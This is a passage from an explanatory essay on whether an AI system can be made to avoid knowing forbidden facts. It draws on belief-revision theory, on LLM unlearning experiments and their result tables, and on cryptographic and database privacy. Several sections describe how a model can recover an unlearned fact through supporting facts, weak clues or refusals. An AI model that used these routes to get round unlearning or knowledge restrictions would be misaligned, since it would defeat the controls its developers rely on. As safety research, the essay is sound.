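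Gärdenfors reports that both policies are also too extreme for logically closed sets. If an agent replaces a belief with its opposite by keeping a single remainder, it ends up with an opinion on every sentence in its language. Keeping only what the remainders share leaves it with just the new belief and its consequences. Under the 1985 theory, the agent therefore selects the best remainders and keeps the beliefs they share.

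Choosing the best remainders requires a ranking that can't be derived from logic alone. Gärdenfors ranks beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, roughly how useful each one is for planning and inquiry, and gives up the least entrenched. He distinguishes entrenchment from certainty, because an agent can be equally sure of two facts but need one much more than the other.

The designers of an information-averse AI would have to provide this ranking along with the prohibition. An AI that works for a marriage registry needs the husband fact, while one that handles school admissions needs the father fact, so the two would give up different facts to comply with the same prohibition.

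How the AI uses the ranking also matters. One simple method drops every belief that does not rank above the forbidden one. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under this method, if she gives up the higher-ranked belief, she must also give up the other, even though they are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this consequence highly implausible.

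### What a minimal contraction leaves behind

In the 1985 theory, contraction satisfies a condition called recovery, which means that an agent that gives up a belief and later regains it also regains everything else it lost. This is convenient for someone who has made a mistake but bad for keeping secrets.

Suppose an AI knows that the combination of a safe is 4719, and its designers forbid it to know that the first digit is 4. The AI has to give up the whole combination, because the combination implies the first digit. But recovery requires it to keep the belief "If the first digit is 4, the combination is 4719", so if someone tells it the first digit, it can deduce the other three.

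You can avoid this by working with a *belief base*, a set of beliefs that the agent holds independently, and treating everything else it believes as derived. When a derived belief loses its support, the agent drops it. The agent believed "If the first digit is 4, the combination is 4719" only because it knew the combination, so it drops that belief when it no longer knows the combination. Recovery does not hold in general for belief bases, which makes them a better model for specifying forbidden knowledge.

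In a belief base, a *kernel* of a fact is a set of beliefs that implies the fact but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. Stopping the fact from following requires removing at least one belief from every kernel. With the rules held fixed, the forbidden fact about Camila has one kernel made up of the father and husband facts, and another made up of the two facts about Nora. Either fact can be removed from each kernel, so there are four minimal ways to protect the secret. With ten such pairs and no facts in common, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

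### How much one secret can cost

Wu and colleagues brought this problem to language models and named the goal *deep unlearning*. If K is what the model knew and U is the set of facts it has lost, the model has deeply unlearned a fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

That is, k no longer follows from the remaining facts by the given rules. U is minimal if removing only part of it would leave k deducible. The facts left after a minimal removal form a remainder, so choosing a remainder is equivalent to choosing a minimal removal set.

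Wu and colleagues tested this on invented people because real databases are incomplete. For example, some list country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. The invented dataset covers 100 people in four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Forty-eight rules connect the family relationships.

Their program finds a minimal removal set by working backwards from the target fact:

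1. It lists every combination of facts that implies the target by one of the rules. From each combination that is still intact, it removes one fact at random.
2. It does the same for each fact it has removed, so that the AI cannot deduce those facts either.
3. It puts facts back one at a time, as long as the target still does not follow.

Because the choices are random, repeated runs can give different answers. For more than half of the facts, the program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Protecting a single fact sometimes required removing more than ten facts.

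These numbers depend on the rules. As printed, two of the ten rules for "child" would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, creating routes that do not exist in real families. The husband rule is also wrong if Wyatt is Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. No rule covers surnames, though people in this data normally have their father's. An AI that lost the father fact could therefore still make a good guess from the name Ross, but the definition doesn't cover probabilistic guesses.

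Wu and colleagues trained four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the data. They then tried four unlearning methods on 55 family facts, one fact at a time. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so the model becomes less likely to produce the target sentence.

They scored the results in two ways. *Recall* compares the facts that the model lost with each minimal removal set U* and takes the best match:

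Recall = max over U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|.

If the best-matching set contains five facts and the model lost four of them, recall is 0.8. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, where accuracy averaged 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8. To protect just one fact, the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept. Accuracy fell more for other family relationships than for birthplaces and jobs. If the aim was only to remove the target fact itself, gradient ascent could do so with little other damage.

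Even a recall of 0.8 falls short of deep unlearning. By definition, a model that has lost only four of the five facts in a minimal set still retains enough for an ideal reasoner to deduce the target. In fairness, the methods trained only on the target sentence, so any supporting facts that disappeared did so as a side effect.

### Cutting the routes to a fact

An obvious improvement is to find the supporting facts and train the model to forget some of them too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) used outside databases of connected facts to help find them. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues searched the model itself for these facts, then removed as little as they could.

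Their example comes from the Harry Potter novels. Even if a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it may remember that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. The method has three stages:

1. **Search.** The program starts with Ron and asks the model for facts about him. It collects the names in the answer and adds others that it decodes from the model's internal signals. It then asks the model how each name is related to Ron, and repeats the process from the new names until it reaches Ginny or a limit on length.
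2. **Prune.** A language model judges whether the facts along each path really support the target. The program discards the paths that don't, and also checks which facts the model under test knows, using multiple-choice questions with an "Unknown" option.
3. **Cut.** Each remaining fact gets a cost equal to the model's confidence in it. The program finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path, called a minimum cut. The model then unlearns these facts together with the target.

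Suppose there are two paths from Ron to Ginny. One consists of "Ron's father is Arthur", with a confidence of 0.6, and "Arthur's daughter is Ginny", with 0.9. The other consists of "Ron's brother is Fred" (0.5), "Fred's father is Arthur" (0.9), and again "Arthur's daughter is Ginny". Breaking each path at its least certain fact removes a total confidence of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Removing only "Arthur's daughter is Ginny" breaks both paths with a total of 0.9, so that is the minimum cut.

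Confidence takes the place of entrenchment here, although the two can differ, since a model can be very sure of trivia and less sure of something its users need. Wang and colleagues describe confidence only as a proxy for how much losing a fact would matter. A developer who knew what the model was for could use other weights and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

They tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. For each model, they chose 100 target facts from the novels, those with the most supporting paths. They then compared unlearning only the targets, the targets plus all the supporting facts that the search had found, and the targets plus the minimum cut. For Qwen, these lists contained 100, 616 and 236 facts, so the cut included only about a quarter of the supporting facts.

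Wang and colleagues' main score, unlearning effectiveness, measures how thoroughly the model has forgotten the supporting paths. A path's confidence is the model's confidence in the path's least certain fact, since the deduction requires every fact on the path. If, after unlearning, the model answers a question about any fact on the path wrongly or chooses "Unknown", the path scores 1. Otherwise the score is the proportion by which the path's confidence has fallen, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 scores 0.33. They average the scores over the paths for each target, and then over the targets.

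They also measured the damage. For each target they took 30 nearby facts that do not support it, and counted how often the model gave the same answer as before. BBH, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, tested the model's reasoning. The table averages their results over five unlearning methods:

| Model | What it unlearned | Unlearning effectiveness | Same answers on nearby facts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
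| Qwen3.5-27B | Nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| | Targets only | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| | Targets only | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

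On both models, the minimum cut broke more paths than removing only the targets and did much less damage than removing every supporting fact. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed under any policy.

However, a model that gets everything wrong also gets a perfect effectiveness score, because a wrong answer about any fact on a path counts as success. Gemma scored 1.00 after it unlearned all the supporting facts by gradient ascent, but it also changed its answer to every nearby question and scored zero on reasoning.

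Qwen's score of 0.76 after unlearning only the targets is also odd, because the score counts only the supporting paths. Unlearning 100 facts about one fictional world probably damaged the model's memory of related facts. Some targets may also have been supporting facts for other targets.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the minimum cut did better merely because it gave the model more examples to unlearn. They expanded the target-only list for Qwen to 236 examples, the same number as for the cut. This raised average effectiveness from 0.76 to 0.84, about half of the improvement to 0.92 seen with the cut. Choosing the right supporting facts still helped with all five methods, but the average gain was smaller than in the main comparison. The cut also changed more of the model's answers about nearby facts. The model gave the same answers on 79% of them after the cut, compared with 87% after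 training on the expanded list.

The cut also worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, average effectiveness was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. With one method, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest the search may have missed more of the paths to the additional targets. Those targets also had fewer known paths, so each remaining path counted for more in the average. Either way, a category such as knowledge of how to make a weapon could easily contain more than 200 facts.

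### Routes that nobody has found

A minimum cut breaks every path on the list, but the list may be incomplete. Searches of the models found 2,618 usable paths in Qwen and 1,376 in Gemma. Wang and colleagues also built a reference database from the text of the seven novels, and searching it gave 3,197 paths for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma. The model searches found no usable path for 4 of Qwen's 100 targets and 7 of Gemma's.

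Decoding names from the models' internal signals helped a lot. Without it, the search found only 828 usable paths in Gemma, and none for 24 of the targets. Someone who read only the model's answers would therefore have missed many of the paths it could use to recover a fact.

The effectiveness score is incomplete in a similar way. It tests only the paths in the reference database, so a model could score 1 and still be able to deduce the fact by a path that the database is missing. The model may have learned about the characters from films, fan sites and encyclopedias as well as from the novels.

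The search also covers only chains of relations that lead from one person or thing to another, and many deductions don't have this form. Suppose the AI must not learn which of four people opened a safe, but it knows that three of them were abroad at the time. It can deduce the answer by elimination, although no chain of relations connects the culprit to the safe. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) notes that earlier tests of multi-step reasoning focus mainly on chains, and offers a test with a wider range of logical structures.

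Chains have a practical advantage because a computer can find a minimum cut quickly, even across a great many chains. When the supporting facts can combine in any way, the task is to find a minimum set that includes at least one fact from every kernel. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. Wu and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with their recall score, so their program samples minimal sets at random.

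Their definition at least covers every deduction the 48 rules allow, including those nobody has found. But a language model isn't restricted to those rules. The designers can check everything that follows from a fixed set of rules, or partly check how the AI actually reasons, but neither check guarantees that the AI can't work out the answer.

### Theorems have no supporting facts to remove

This assumes that the AI cannot work out what it has lost from what it still knows. It usually can't recover the fact about Camila's husband this way, because she might have married someone else and logic alone can't settle the question. But logic can settle mathematical questions such as whether 333 is prime, so Yudkowsky's example of a mathematician that never learns the answer is much harder to arrange than an AI that never learns about Camila's child.

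Two lines are enough to define multiplication for whole numbers, given addition:

a × 0 = 0

a × (b + 1) = (a × b) + a

If you start from 3 × 0 = 0 and apply the second line 111 times, you get 3 × 111 = 333, so 333 is not prime. Many proofs are shorter, such as casting out nines or multiplying 9 by 37.

If you deleted "333 = 3 × 111" and every other stored fact about 333 from the AI's memory, the AI could quickly work out the equation again. To prevent this by removing premises, you would have to remove part of the definition of multiplication or addition. But the AI uses the same definitions for every other calculation, so it could no longer do tasks such as checking an electricity bill.

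The theory of belief contraction makes an explicit exception for cases like this. If arithmetic is part of the AI's logic, "333 is not prime" can be deduced without any premises. Its only kernel is the empty set, which contains nothing to remove. Every subset of the AI's beliefs implies the theorem, even the empty one, so there are no remainders to choose from. The theory then leaves the AI's beliefs unchanged. As Gärdenfors notes, an agent whose beliefs are logically closed can never retract a logically valid sentence.

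We can avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that an AI believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the idea that a logically closed set represents what an agent is *committed* to believing, which is usually far more than it does believe. An AI that accepts the rules of arithmetic is committed to believing that 333 is not prime, even if it has never done the calculation. Yudkowsky's mathematician is therefore possible, but the prohibition has to limit which derivations the mathematician carries out.

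One such limit would forbid any calculation that gives 333 as the product of two smaller numbers. The AI could still do nearly all of arithmetic, but it would have to stop when asked for 3 × 111 or 9 × 37. The limit would also have to block endlessly many indirect routes, such as casting out nines.

Another possibility is to limit the number of steps the AI can take. This would not work for 333, because a limit tight enough to prevent such a short calculation would also prevent most other arithmetic. It is more promising for very large numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. An AI with a modest limit could therefore multiply large numbers and still not learn those factors, unless someone gave it a faster method or far more computing power.

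## What else must be forbidden when facts are only correlated?

An AI that can't deduce a forbidden fact may still guess it. For example, the surname Ross hints at who Wyatt's father is. Removing supporting facts doesn't prevent such guesses, so the designers must also decide how far permitted facts may shift the AI's probabilities for the forbidden answers.

The strictest rule is that permitted facts may not shift them at all. Claude Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, set this standard for ciphers and called it perfect secrecy. An eavesdropper begins with a probability P(M) for each message M that the sender might have sent. She then intercepts a coded text E. The cipher is perfectly secret if, whatever probabilities she began with,

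P(M | E) = P(M) for every M and every E.

By Bayes' theorem, P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E), so the condition is equivalent to P(E | M) = P(E), which means the coded text must be equally likely whichever message the sender chose. Shannon's eavesdropper has unlimited time and manpower, so her probabilities are those of an ideal reasoner.

To apply the rule to an information-averse AI, let M be the answer to the forbidden question and E be everything the AI may learn. The probability of E must then be the same whichever answer is true.

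### Why the strict rule forbids almost everything

A cipher can meet this standard because the sender encrypts the message with a random secret key. Shannon proved that there must be at least as many possible keys as possible messages. But nobody adds such randomness to what an AI observes about the world. If the forbidden question is whether your basement is flooded, the AI isn't allowed to see a weather report, because heavy rain is more likely if the basement is flooded than if it is dry.

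The rule is even harder to follow when the forbidden subject is people, because even technical tasks contain traces of human motives, which Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. In their transit task, for example, the required distance between stops shows how far people are willing to walk, and the hours of service show roughly when they sleep. Even an AI that sees only chess problems can learn something about how far ahead the composers expect a solver to think.

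Under perfect secrecy, the designers could therefore hardly give the AI a task. That seems a good reason to relax the rule, but if the relaxed rule lets through every fact that shifts the probabilities only slightly, the small shifts add up.

### Twenty weak clues

The effect of a clue is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of another. When an AI learns E, it multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely E is under one answer than under the other:

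odds after E = odds before E × P(E | flooded) / P(E | dry).

Suppose the AI starts with even odds that your basement is flooded, then learns that your electricity bill is a little above average. If such a bill is 1.2 times as likely with a flood as without one, the odds become 1.2 to 1, a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, so the AI has learned almost nothing about the flood.

Now suppose the AI learns twenty clues of the same strength. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the basement was flooded, learning one clue wouldn't change the probability of another. The odds of a flood are then 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, so the AI is about 97% sure of a flood.

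A designer who checked the clues one at a time would have allowed all twenty. Forbidding any single clue would achieve very little, because the AI would already be almost 97% sure from the other nineteen.

Twenty clues rarely all point the same way, though. If a clue is 1.2 times as likely to point towards the truth as away from it, it points the right way 6 times in 11. On average the AI would need about 220 clues before the right ones outnumbered the wrong ones by twenty, which is not many for a system that reads millions of documents. But clues that repeat each other don't count separately, so twenty reports of the same electricity bill count as one clue.

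Shannon worked out a similar case with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message along the alphabet by the same secret number of places. For a passage beginning "creases to", he calculated the probability an eavesdropper should give each possible reading as she intercepts more letters. The uncertainties below are his figures converted into bits.

| Letters intercepted | Probability of the correct reading | Remaining uncertainty |
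|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4.1 bits |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3.2 bits |
| 3 | 0.11 | 2.0 bits |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.9 bits |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

A single coded letter is perfectly secret because it could stand for any letter of the alphabet. The eavesdropper can only guess from how common each letter is in English, which she already knew. Each of the five letters is secret in this way when seen alone, but together they reveal the message. Her uncertainty shrinks with each letter she sees, but after four she would still favour a wrong reading, giving it a probability of 0.63.

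### Two facts that reveal nothing separately

The designers might hope to catch the problem early by watching for the first small shifts. This fails when the shifts are exactly zero until the last fact arrives. Suppose your neighbour knows whether your basement is flooded. She tosses a fair coin and sets her porch light according to this table:

| Basement | Coin | Porch light |
|---|---|---|
| flooded | heads | on |
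| flooded | tails | off |
| dry | heads | off |
| dry | tails | on |

An AI that sees only the light learns nothing about the basement, because the light is on with probability ½ whether the basement is flooded or dry. If the AI put the chance of a flood at 0.2 before seeing the light, it still does afterwards. An AI that sees only the coin also learns nothing, since the neighbour tossed it without regard to the basement. But an AI that knows both can work out whether the basement is flooded. Cryptographers call the coin and the light *shares* of the secret.

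Each share passes Shannon's test, so the designers can permit either one but not both, as with the father fact and the husband fact.

You might think that the designers could fix this by listing more secrets. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, show that it doesn't help. Their example has a database of at least three random bits, every one of which is a secret. Imagine three basements, each equally likely to be flooded or dry. Whenever someone queries the database, it gives one of two reports, chosen at random:

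- whether the second basement is in the same state as the first, and whether the third is;
- whether the number of flooded basements is odd or even.

Suppose the first and third basements are flooded and the second is dry. The comparison report shows that the first and third basements match and the second differs from them. This leaves two possibilities, flooded–dry–flooded and dry–flooded–dry, so each basement still has a 50% chance of being flooded. The other report shows that the number of flooded basements is even, which also leaves each at 50%. Together, the reports leave only flooded–dry–flooded. Getting both reports takes only three queries on average.

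So designers have to permit or forbid the AI's whole body of information, not just each fact separately. If the AI holds E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, someone has to check P(H | E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ) and recheck it whenever the AI learns something. A final check isn't enough, because twenty clues for a flood followed by twenty equally strong clues against one would leave the AI where it began, even though it was 97% sure of a flood halfway through.

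### An impossible goal for databases

Statisticians faced this problem long before it came up in AI, because they publish facts about populations while trying to protect the people in them. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without that access. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a useful database can't meet this goal in general.

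They illustrate the proof with a person's height. Suppose a woman's exact height is private, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American broadcaster, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little on its own, but anyone who also has the published average can work out her exact height. Gross doesn't have to be Lithuanian or appear in the database, so she couldn't have protected herself by refusing to take part.

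The general argument builds a hint like this for any useful database:

1. Pick some yes-or-no questions that the database answers and that nobody could reliably guess in advance. Write the answers as a string of bits, w.
2. Turn w into a shorter string, r, that looks like a series of fair coin tosses to anyone who hasn't used the database. A mathematical tool called a randomness extractor does this.
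3. Write the secret as a string of the same length, y. The hint is z = y ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.
4. Anyone with the hint and the database can look up w, compute r, and recover the secret as z ⊕ r.

If the secret is 1011 and r is 0110, the hint z is 1101. Combining z with r gives back 1011. r corresponds to the neighbour's coin and z to her porch light, so each is useless without the other.

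Dwork and Naor calculate that someone with both the hint and the database finds the secret with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that there was no secret of the right length to find. Someone with only the hint finds it with probability at most μ + δ + 2^(−ℓ). Here μ is an upper limit on the chance of finding the secret from the database without the hint, δ measures how far r falls short of true coin tosses, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. For a 20-bit secret, the last term is about one in a million. Adding noise to the published answers doesn't help if they stay close to the true ones, because a more robust kind of extractor can recover the same r from slightly wrong answers.

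The proof assumes that the database is useful, since one that returned only blank pages would reveal nothing. It also assumes that the answers are hard to predict. Otherwise, people could guess w, work out r, and use the hint to learn the secret without the database. The proof also allows the hint to depend on the data, so whoever writes the hint may know both the database's contents and the secret.

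That last assumption is the easiest to doubt. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". They prove that a damaging hint exists for every useful database, but nobody may ever have written it down. Milder hints are common in ordinary speech, because people often describe things by comparison. If you tell a friend that the water has reached the same step as in the 2014 flood, your friend can use an old insurance report to learn what your basement looks like today.

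For an information-averse AI, the permitted information takes the place of the database. If the AI learns anything hard to predict from it, some possible hint would let the AI work out a forbidden answer from what it learned. The designers can therefore certify a fact as safe only under assumptions about what else the AI knows or may learn.

A cipher can keep a secret because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A database can't, because its intended user is also the person the secret must be kept from. An information-averse AI has the same problem, because it has to learn about your street to forecast electricity demand, and the reasoning that makes it good at this would also reveal the flood.

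### Setting a tolerance

If the designers can't keep leakage at zero, they can set a limit on it. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, offer a framework for doing this with databases. Someone who knows the subject has to supply:

- the *secrets*, which are statements such as "Bob has cancer";
- *pairs* of secrets that nobody should be able to tell apart;
- a set of *assumed beliefs*, each of them a probability distribution, θ, that describes how an attacker thinks the data came about;
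- a tolerance, ε.

Let ω be anything the database might release, and let sᵢ and sⱼ be one of the pairs. For every pair, every θ in the set and every possible ω, the framework requires

e^(−ε) ≤ [P(sᵢ | ω, θ) / P(sⱼ | ω, θ)] ÷ [P(sᵢ | θ) / P(sⱼ | θ)] ≤ e^ε.

The middle part is the odds after the release divided by the odds before it. If ε is 0, the odds cannot change, which is perfect secrecy for the listed pairs and beliefs. If ε is 0.69, e^ε is about 2, so the odds can at most double or halve. An AI that starts at 50% could rise to at most 67%, and one that starts at 20% to at most 33%.

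A limit on odds works better than a limit in percentage points when a forbidden answer starts out very unlikely. The safe described earlier has 10,000 possible combinations and locks after three wrong tries. A limit of ten percentage points would let the AI's probability for one combination rise from 0.0001 to about 0.1. If all the combinations start out equally likely and the odds between any two may at most double, the three likeliest can have a total probability of no more than about 0.0006, which is within the limit of one in a thousand.

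Designers can permit some partial answers by choosing which pairs to name. If they list "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" as a pair but leave out "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy", the database may reveal that Bob is ill but not which of the two diseases he has. Kifer and Machanavajjhala protect salaries in a similar way, pairing each range of possible salaries with the next range up, so that people can learn Bob's salary roughly but not to within 10,000.

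The assumed beliefs are harder to supply. If the designers leave them out and try to protect against every attacker, they must allow for attackers who believe in any possible connection between the facts. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that the output would then have to be almost equally likely for any two databases, which makes it useless. The designers therefore have to rule out some beliefs, and the guarantee holds only for those they keep.

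### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

Suppose the designers of an AI assume that basements flood when pipes burst, and that pipes in different houses burst independently. They calculate that news of floods in every other basement on the street would reveal nothing about yours, so they permit it. But the AI knows that all the houses share a drain. On hearing the news, it raises the probability of a flood in your basement from 0.2 to 0.7, which multiplies the odds by more than nine. The tolerance failed even though the designers calculated correctly, because their assumptions left out the drain.

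Kifer and Machanavajjhala give an example in which the error is harder to notice. Students take an oral exam one at a time, in order of their ID numbers. The examiners want to publish how many have finished without revealing who, so they add random noise to the count. Say there are 100 students, and the noise ensures that one more finished student changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1.

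This would protect each student if their records were independent, but the last student has finished only if everyone has. A published figure of 0 is about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely if nobody has finished as if all 100 have, so it practically proves that the last student is still waiting. Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that the examiners can't publish anything meaningful here without leaking too much. Yet publishing the figure would satisfy differential privacy, the best-known guarantee for databases.

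The designers can also be wrong about what people already know. Suppose a publisher has released the exact sum of each pair of neighbouring cells in a table of counts, and later releases every cell separately with noise added. A reader can use the exact sums to turn each noisy cell into an estimate of the first cell. If the table has 100 cells and the noise in each is typically about 14, the average of the 100 estimates is typically off by only 1.4.

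Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *hedging privacy* is one way to guard against a wrong guess. The publisher states its best guess about how the data arose, and the guarantee also covers rival beliefs that explain the data at least as well. It doesn't cover beliefs that explain the data worse, since anyone who held them would draw implausible conclusions. This protects a publisher that is wrong about how common a disease is, for example. But the rival beliefs in their version still treat the records as independent, so it wouldn't have helped the last student.

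These mistakes are more likely with an AI, because it keeps learning which things are connected. Researchers already test how much language models can infer from short pieces of ordinary text, and a system that is good at this will find connections its designers never listed. The assumed beliefs have to cover what the AI might come to believe, as well as what it believes when the designers write the specification.

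### How a tolerance runs out

Since a tolerance applies to everything the AI knows, each new fact uses up part of it. Independent clues multiply the odds, so the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up. If the clues cost ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the total cost is

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

A clue that favours one answer by 1.2 to 1 counts as ln 1.2, or about 0.18, towards the AI's limit. If the odds may at most double, that limit is ln 2, or about 0.69. Starting from even odds, the AI can learn three of the twenty clues, which take it to 63%. A fourth would take it past 67%, the point where the odds have doubled, so it must turn down the other seventeen, even if one of them is the most useful fact for its job. The designers therefore need to rank the facts by usefulness, as they did when they chose which supporting facts to give up.

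The AI must also measure every shift from the same starting point. If it measured each shift from its latest probabilities instead, every clue would count as a shift of 0.18, which is below the limit of 0.69, and the AI would end up learning all twenty clues.

Adding up how much each fact reveals gives the wrong total when the facts reveal more together than they do separately. The neighbour's coin and her porch light each reveal nothing alone, but together they reveal the forbidden fact completely. Kifer and Machanavajjhala had noted that the budgets in their framework don't always add up, and Bai and colleagues worked out what is needed for them to do so.

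Roughly, every complete situation in which the basement is flooded needs a counterpart in which it is dry, and the *same* counterpart must make every permitted report nearly as likely. Suppose the basement is flooded and the coin shows heads, so the light is on. If the basement were dry and the coin showed tails, the light would still be on, but the coin would differ. If the coin showed heads instead, the light would be off. No counterpart matches both, so the budget can't add up. The general condition also allows a weighted mixture of counterparts, but mixtures can fail once someone processes the reports further, as any AI would.

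This condition is stricter than checking each report alone, and it has the same form as differential privacy. Bai and colleagues show how to meet it by adding an amount of noise that depends on how closely the data are connected. In their example of an infectious disease, a sick person is very likely to infect close family, less likely to infect friends, and least likely to infect acquaintances. The designers can use estimates of these effects to set the noise so that the privacy losses add up again. The estimates are still assumptions about the world, and the method works only where someone can add noise to the facts before the AI sees them.

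If the designers run several AIs, they also have to decide whether the AIs share a budget. Two AIs that are each allowed three clues could learn six between them, then pool them and reach odds of about 3 to 1. Kifer and Machanavajjhala similarly point out that two organisations publishing related data have to coordinate if they want the combined release to be safe.

Each forbidden question needs its own budget, and one fact can draw on many budgets at once. An AI may learn a fact only if it fits within all of them. The AI can still learn enough to do a useful task. The designers of the transit AI could set a large budget for "How far will people walk to a stop?" and a very small one for "Which flaws do these auditors tend to miss?" A survey of walking distances might then use most of the first budget and almost none of the second.

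## Can an AI avoid a fact without first knowing it?

To stay within a budget, an AI has to reject facts before it learns them. If it must read a plumber's letter to find out that the letter reveals a flood in your basement, it has already learned about the flood. So it seems an AI can't avoid a fact unless it already knows the fact well enough to recognise it.

Much of this puzzle goes away once we separate a question from its answer. If you have recorded a football match to watch later, you can avoid the score by staying away from the sports news. You need to know which question to leave open, but not its answer. Similarly, an AI can see that opening an envelope marked "Basement inspection: results" would reveal whether there is a flood, and leave it closed.

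Research on database confidentiality relies on the same separation. In *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Weibert assume that a user has seen the whole list of "potential secrets" but doesn't know which are true. The administrator writes the list without regard to the database's contents, so some of the sentences on it are false.

A request doesn't always show which fact its answer will reveal, though. Suppose the AI must not learn whether 333 is prime, and someone asks it for 3 × 111. The request doesn't mention 333, so to refuse only the multiplications that give 333, the AI would have to do this one. It could make a rough estimate instead. Since 111 is between 100 and 120, the product is between 300 and 360, and the AI could refuse any multiplication whose estimate leaves 333 possible. It would lose some harmless answers, such as 3 × 115 = 345, but it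 would never have to work out that 3 × 111 = 333.

The AI also needs some grasp of the forbidden subject. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose developers don't want it to reason about tigers. The developers remove the concept of a tiger completely but leave "cat", along with "big" and "striped", which the model needs for zebras. A user can then describe a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. *UnUnlearning* uses the example to argue that removing knowledge is not enough. The example also shows a problem for aversion, because a model with no concept of a tiger can't notice that the conversation has turned to tigers.

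### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose a filter reads the AI's mail and holds back letters that look too revealing. If the basement is flooded, it blocks a letter about the basement with probability 0.9. If the basement is dry, it blocks such a letter with probability 0.1. An AI that starts with even odds and sees one block should change its odds of a flood to

1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 to 1,

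which is a probability of 90%. It hasn't read a word of the letter. A second, independent block would bring the probability to almost 99%. Even a letter that gets through is informative before the AI opens it, because its arrival lowers the probability of a flood from 50% to 10%.

If the filter blocked every letter about the basement, whether the basement was flooded or dry, the AI would learn nothing from a block. In general, let H be the statement that the basement is flooded and K everything the AI already knows. A block gives nothing away if

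P(block | H, K) = P(block | not-H, K).

This is Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, applied to the block itself.

To avoid a fact without getting clues about it, an AI must base the decision to avoid it only on the question and on what it already knows (K). The AI could have predicted the decision from these, so the decision can't change the probabilities it assigns to the answers. If the decision also depends on the answer, a block will be more likely under one answer than under another in at least some situations, and the AI can use the difference as a clue.

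An AI can follow this rule without knowing the answer, because the rule doesn't use the answer. The safest way to avoid a fact therefore doesn't require knowing it.

The AI can still learn the answer indirectly. If the basement floods, plumbers, insurers and neighbours will send letters. A filter that blocks everything about the basement will handle each letter correctly, but it will block far more letters in a week with a flood. If the AI can count the blocked letters, it can guess why there are so many. To prevent this, the filter would have to hide the number or report the same number every week.

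### Censors in databases

Controlled query evaluation is a way of protecting secrets in a database while people are using it. George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet published an early version in 1983. Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, later put the main versions into a common framework. A typical system works like this:

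1. It keeps a log of what the user presumably knows, beginning with general knowledge.
2. When the user asks something, a program called a censor works out what the user could infer from the answer together with the log.
3. If the user could infer a secret, the system refuses to answer or gives a false answer. Otherwise it answers truthfully.
4. It adds what the user has learned to the log and waits for the next query.

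The system is safe if, for every secret, some other possible database in which the secret isn't true would have given exactly the same answers. The user then can't rule out that the secret is false. Later work, including *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024), keeps this standard.

An obvious censor fails the test. Suppose an employer may not learn that a job applicant has cancer, but may learn that she doesn't. If the censor refuses only when the true answer is yes, an employer who knows how the censor works can infer the answer from the refusal. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, call this a meta inference. Their remedy is to refuse more often, so that a refusal has more than one possible cause. What that takes depends on whether the database always has an answer:

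| What the database contains | Obvious censor | Safe censor, complete records | Safe censor, incomplete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has cancer | refuses | refuses | refuses |
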